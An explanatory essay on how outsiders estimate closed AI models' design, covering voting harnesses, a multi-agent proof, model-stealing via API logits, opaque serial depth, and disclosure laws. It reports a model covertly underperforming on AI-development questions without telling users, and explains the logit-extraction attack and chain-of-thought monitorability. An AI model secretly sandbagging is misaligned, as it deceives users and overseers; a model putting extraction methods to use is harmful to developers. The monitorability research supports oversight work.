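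Voting had helped only a little in the addition task described earlier. It may have helped more here because each request contained only the current position, so neither a long history nor old mistakes could affect the answer. Consistent with this explanation, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

The formula assumes that the right answer is the most likely one on every move, not just on average. If a model misread one position most of the time, more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues found that errors clustered on certain moves, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

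Most real tasks can't be divided this cleanly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a few lines describe the whole situation, a fixed rule determines each move, and the harness can compare two answers by checking whether they are identical. But two correct repairs to a program rarely match word for word, and a repair that looks right by itself can break something elsewhere. An agent also can't undo some steps, such as sending an email.

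Larger pieces make voting impractical. At 99% accuracy per step, an attempt at a 100-step piece is entirely correct 37% of the time, and an attempt at a 500-step piece 0.7% of the time, so the harness would need many more attempts to get matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they describe finding a good division automatically as an open problem. Their result shows that a small model can execute a very long plan that people have made for it.

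### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A harness can also run many copies of a model at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. Politis' *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem in 88 Hours* reports that the agents shared information while trying different approaches, and that they ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The problem took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, according to OpenAI figures that Willison reproduces. Astra then spent another 17 hours converting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

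If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. That total isn't the model's time horizon, which describes a single agent. A team can succeed even if each agent is very unlikely to. If 10,000 agents each had one chance in 1,000 of finding a proof, and their attempts were independent, at least one would find it more than 99.99% of the time. A proof checker would then identify a correct proof.

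OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so they weren't independent. Sharing probably made the team stronger, but it also meant that no single agent had to keep track of the whole job. OpenAI had the agents try every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and an estimate of their time horizon would have to include the failures as well as the success.

The proof is still strong evidence of what the model and its harness can do together. OpenAI could measure how much the team added by giving a single agent the same problems and the same number of tokens. But at 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens, so the comparison would have to use easier problems.

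## Claude Mythos: what outsiders can learn about a closed model

Outsiders can run a closed model in a different harness, but they can't count its parameters or check whether any of its layers repeat. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in early April 2026, and METR later put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Within two weeks of the release, a programmer had published a detailed guess at its design. The guess is poorly reasoned, but outsiders have better ways to estimate what is inside a closed model, and European regulators can request some of this information.

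### From behaviour to design

The guess, called OpenMythos, is working code for a looped transformer built much like Huginn. Its preset models range from 1 billion parameters and 16 loops to 1 trillion parameters and 64 loops. Its author, Kye Gomez, released version 0.4.0 on 20 April, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software.

Gomez suspects that Mythos is a looped model because impressions of it match findings about such models. Looped models can combine facts in ways not seen in training, and Mythos feels different from other models on new questions. Looped models trained on five-step chains can handle ten steps by running more loops, and Mythos handles long plans and multi-step mathematics "without explicit chain-of-thought". Looping also helps reasoning more than memory, and Mythos's recall of facts "can be inconsistent".

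A disclaimer at the top describes the project as "based solely on publicly available research and speculation" and unconnected to Anthropic. The rest of the text is less careful. For example, it says Mythos "almost certainly" has a mechanism for deciding when to stop looping, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the model loops at all.

The main problem is that a larger or better-trained model without a loop would behave the same way. Suppose someone gives a looped design a 10% chance before hearing anything about Mythos. If a looped model has a 90% chance of showing this behaviour and an equally advanced ordinary model has an 80% chance, then observing it raises that chance to only 11%. To learn much about the design, outsiders would need to see behaviour that is much more likely with a loop than without one.

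Two of the impressions are also doubtful. According to The Batch, Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, always writes out its reasoning, at an adjustable length, so good results on long problems don't show that the model reasons silently. Claude Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions, scored higher than every other model on a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis. It ranked only 15th on how often it admits ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer, and a user could easily mistake that tendency to guess for inconsistent recall. Mythos Preview may have been different, though few people had access to it when Gomez wrote.

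Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the project as a falsifiable hypothesis, but in practice only Anthropic can check whether Mythos uses this architecture. Running the project's code doesn't test the claim, because the code contains no part of Mythos. The code is still a readable example of how a looped model works.

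### What developers disclose

According to The Batch's overview of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic published prices, maximum input and output lengths, many benchmark scores, and a lengthy system card about risks. It did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods. OpenAI's policy for Astra is similar, apart from Pachocki's statement about depth. Cursor is more open about its Composer models, partly because it built the recent ones on a public base model.

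| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Cursor's Composer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion used per token (Composer 2 and 2.5) |
| Loops | undisclosed | undisclosed, but total depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's | design of the base model is public |
| Training computation | company-wide spending only | a reported number of chips | rough comparisons between versions |
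| Share spent after pre-training | undisclosed | undisclosed | over half (Composer 1.5) |
| Training tasks | undisclosed | general description | types and examples, but not the data |

The undisclosed details would help most in explaining success at long tasks. If outsiders knew the parameter counts, loop counts and reinforcement learning compute for two successive models, they could at least see which of the three had changed.

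Companies also disclose only part of what they know about how well people can follow their models' reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects problems by reading it, and how much reading it helps the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covered all four. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies founded, also recommends publishing tests of this kind.

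To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose more about its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus filed on 26 October. The filing reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't reveal what any one model cost to train. If Mythos 5 accounted for 5% of it, the cost would be about $450 million, and at 40% about $3.6 billion.

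The prospectus also covers Anthropic's plans for compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that these include the company's own data centres, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals presumably count different things. Mowshowitz also identifies "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan, but the phrase refers to using AI to improve AI, not to looped layers. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways concerns the size or design of a model.

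### Estimating size from price and speed

Running a larger model costs more, so price is a clue to size. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens. Composer 2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, costs $2.50 in its standard mode. If price rose in proportion to the parameters used per token, Fable 5 would use 20 times as many, or 640 billion. But Cursor also sells Composer 2.5 in a fast mode for $15, and starting from that price gives only about 107 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of six even though they rely on the same reference model, and neither accounts for profit margins or differences in hardware.

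Speed is another clue to a model's size. For each new token, the chips have to read from memory every parameter that the token uses. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second needs 4 milliseconds to read 32 billion one-byte parameters, which limits it to 250 tokens per second for one user. Eight chips sharing the work could in theory reach 2,000, but outsiders don't know how many chips a company uses. Companies can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which makes the large model look smaller than it is.

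In December 2024, Epoch AI used prices and speeds to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. It warned that the figures could easily be off by a factor of two. The method seems unlikely to get much more accurate than that, and it may be less accurate for newer models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

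Neither clue can reveal a loop, because a looped model needs about as much computation, and about as much data read from memory, as a similar ordinary model of the same depth.

### Estimating size from rare facts and leaked numbers

Tests of obscure facts measure something closer to the total number of parameters. A model can often reason its way to the answer to a problem, but it must have memorized the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century politician. In the Ouro experiments, small models stored about two bits per parameter whether or not they looped. Researchers can estimate a closed model's size by testing open models of known size, plotting their scores against their parameter counts, and finding the size that matches the closed model's score.

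A model's size is hard to estimate from its scores because scores rise slowly with size. If having ten times as many parameters added 10 percentage points, a closed model that scored 3 points higher because its developer chose better training text would look twice as large as it is. Fable 5's first place in factual recall suggests that it is very large, but training on more facts could also explain the result.

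Outsiders could in principle detect a loop by combining the clues. A model that uses as much computation as a very large one but has only as much knowledge as a small one would be a good candidate. But the estimates of computation and knowledge both have such large errors that only a model with many loops would stand out. Two loops would double the ratio of computation to knowledge, which is no more than the usual error in one of the estimates.

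The most precise method uses information that leaks through a company's programming interface. Just before a model chooses a token, it holds a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of its layers. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens:

scores = *W* × *h*

Here *h* is the list of *d* numbers and *W* is the matrix. For every prompt, the list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*. If *d* were 2, every list would lie on a single flat plane, even with 100,000 scores in each. An outsider who collects more than *d* full lists can find the width by calculating how many of them are independent.

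In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) found the widths of two of OpenAI's older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for less than $20. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated a width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and suggested that it had around 7 billion parameters.

The attack can recover a model's width exactly, but estimating the parameter count from the width requires a guess. An ordinary transformer has about 12 × *L* × *d*² parameters, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the width. With a width of 4,096, that gives 6.4 billion for 32 layers and 16 billion for 80. A mixture-of-experts model could have far more at the same width, and the width gives no information about loops. OpenAI and Google have since restricted the features that made the attack cheap.

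### How deep a model can think unseen

These methods reveal little about serial depth, the subject of the dispute over loops. A developer can calculate it directly, but first needs a definition that works for unusual designs. Counting layers isn't enough, because "layer" has no fixed definition. To avoid this problem, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between steps that people can read.

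The measure breaks a model down into simple operations with at most two inputs each, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add them in two pairs and then add the results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output:

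- The first layer multiplies the input by a learned number (1 step) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a total of 2.
- The second layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a total of 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the network ran three times and passed its raw output back to itself each time, the depth would be 27. If it wrote a readable word after each run instead, the depth would stay at 9. Similarly, a long chain of thought that people can understand adds serial computation without adding opaque depth.

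Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. These figures are upper limits, because a different arrangement of the same computation might need fewer steps. Designs that reason in raw internal numbers instead of text could be much deeper, since their depth grows with every step of reasoning. A model that kept unreadable memories from one conversation to the next would have no fixed limit on its depth.

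The least settled part of the definition is what counts as readable. Under Redwood Research's working answer, tokens count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The answer also requires that the developer not add new symbols without a human meaning, or alter the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. Tokens still count after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to read. A company can therefore calculate the depth before it trains a model, but the measure doesn't show whether the trained model's reasoning is clear or honest.

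For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context window of about a million tokens, they are 13 and 20. Each layer therefore contributes 52 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps, which gives the model a depth of 5,340. Running all the layers twice doubles this to 10,680, the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 such layers.

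The same formula gives a depth of about 6,000 steps for the largest version of OpenMythos, which runs a single 16,384-wide layer 64 times. Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. So even if Gomez were right about Mythos, the loop might mostly replace ordinary layers instead of adding many more steps of computation before each word.

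Different versions of the measure give very different numbers. When Redwood Research counts more complicated operations as one step, it gets a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier figure. It also found that a routine for rescaling numbers adds about 12,200 steps to the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. The routine handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned parameters, so it can't be doing hidden reasoning. Redwood Research treats this result as a flaw in its definition.

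### A proposal to publish depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. To avoid confusion between methods, a company could give the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

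An outside organisation would verify the figures without needing to see the designs. Interviews with employees and a confidential way for them to report false figures could be enough. Redwood Research also suggests comparing a new design's effect on answers given without a chain of thought with its effect on overall ability. A disproportionate improvement in answers without a chain of thought would be a warning sign.

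These reports are meant to improve safety, but they would also help explain progress on long tasks. If Mythos Preview were as deep as Claude Opus 4.6, more computation before each word couldn't explain its longer time horizon. If it were four times as deep, the loop hypothesis would deserve much more attention, although the extra depth could also come from ordinary layers. Either way, the reports wouldn't show how much of the gain came from size and how much from training.

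### Reasons for secrecy

Redwood Research concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property. Full-scale experiments are expensive, and many fail. A competitor that knew a rival had settled on two loops, or on a certain share of reinforcement learning, could avoid much of that cost. Anthropic also guards against this in its products. The Batch reports that Fable 5 at first, without telling users, deliberately gave weaker answers to questions about building advanced AI. After complaints, Anthropic changed it to refuse openly or pass the question to a less capable model.

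Security is another reason to withhold details. Mythos 5 can break into software that experts had considered secure, and a detailed recipe could help others build a model with the same ability and no safeguards. Publicity can also spread a technique that its critics would like to contain, such as Astra's looping.

These reasons are much stronger for some details than for others. Training tasks and methods are probably the most valuable secrets, because a competitor could use them directly. A parameter count or a depth relative to an open model reveals far less. OpenAI apparently agreed, since Pachocki compared Astra's depth to GPT-4's. Companies may also withhold details because nobody requires them to publish, and because a number without context can mislead customers into thinking that a smaller model must be worse.

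### What regulators see and what the public sees

The EU AI Act requires companies to record most of the missing details, but not to publish them. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods, and the computation used in training. The Act doesn't mention loops or the share of reinforcement learning, but both would presumably count as design choices or training methods.

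The Act's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code includes a standard form that sets out who gets which details.

| Information | European regulators, on request | Companies that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | a range | not required |
| Architecture | description and main design choices | brief general description | not required |
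| Training computation | yes | no | not required |
| Training data | detailed description | types and origin | a summary |

The form's highest range covers everything above a trillion parameters, so it would barely narrow down the size of a model like Mythos, even for Anthropic's business customers. Officials who receive the full documentation have to protect trade secrets.

The Act has stricter rules for models that could pose large-scale risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of them. Developers must notify the Commission about these models, test them and report serious incidents. Under the code, they also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, with a high-level description of its architecture and training. They have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission has been able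 to enforce these duties since August 2026. These duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so an internal prototype could escape them. Redwood Research's proposal would cover such prototypes.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes more information public but requires almost no disclosure about model design. It covers models whose training, including any later training, used more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The developer doesn't have to publish the number of parameters, the architecture or the exact amount of computation, and it may remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the cuts.

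California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents to it. These reports cover safety risks rather than how the models are designed. Under these two laws, only European regulators have a clear right to ask Anthropic whether Mythos has a loop, and they couldn't freely publish the answer.
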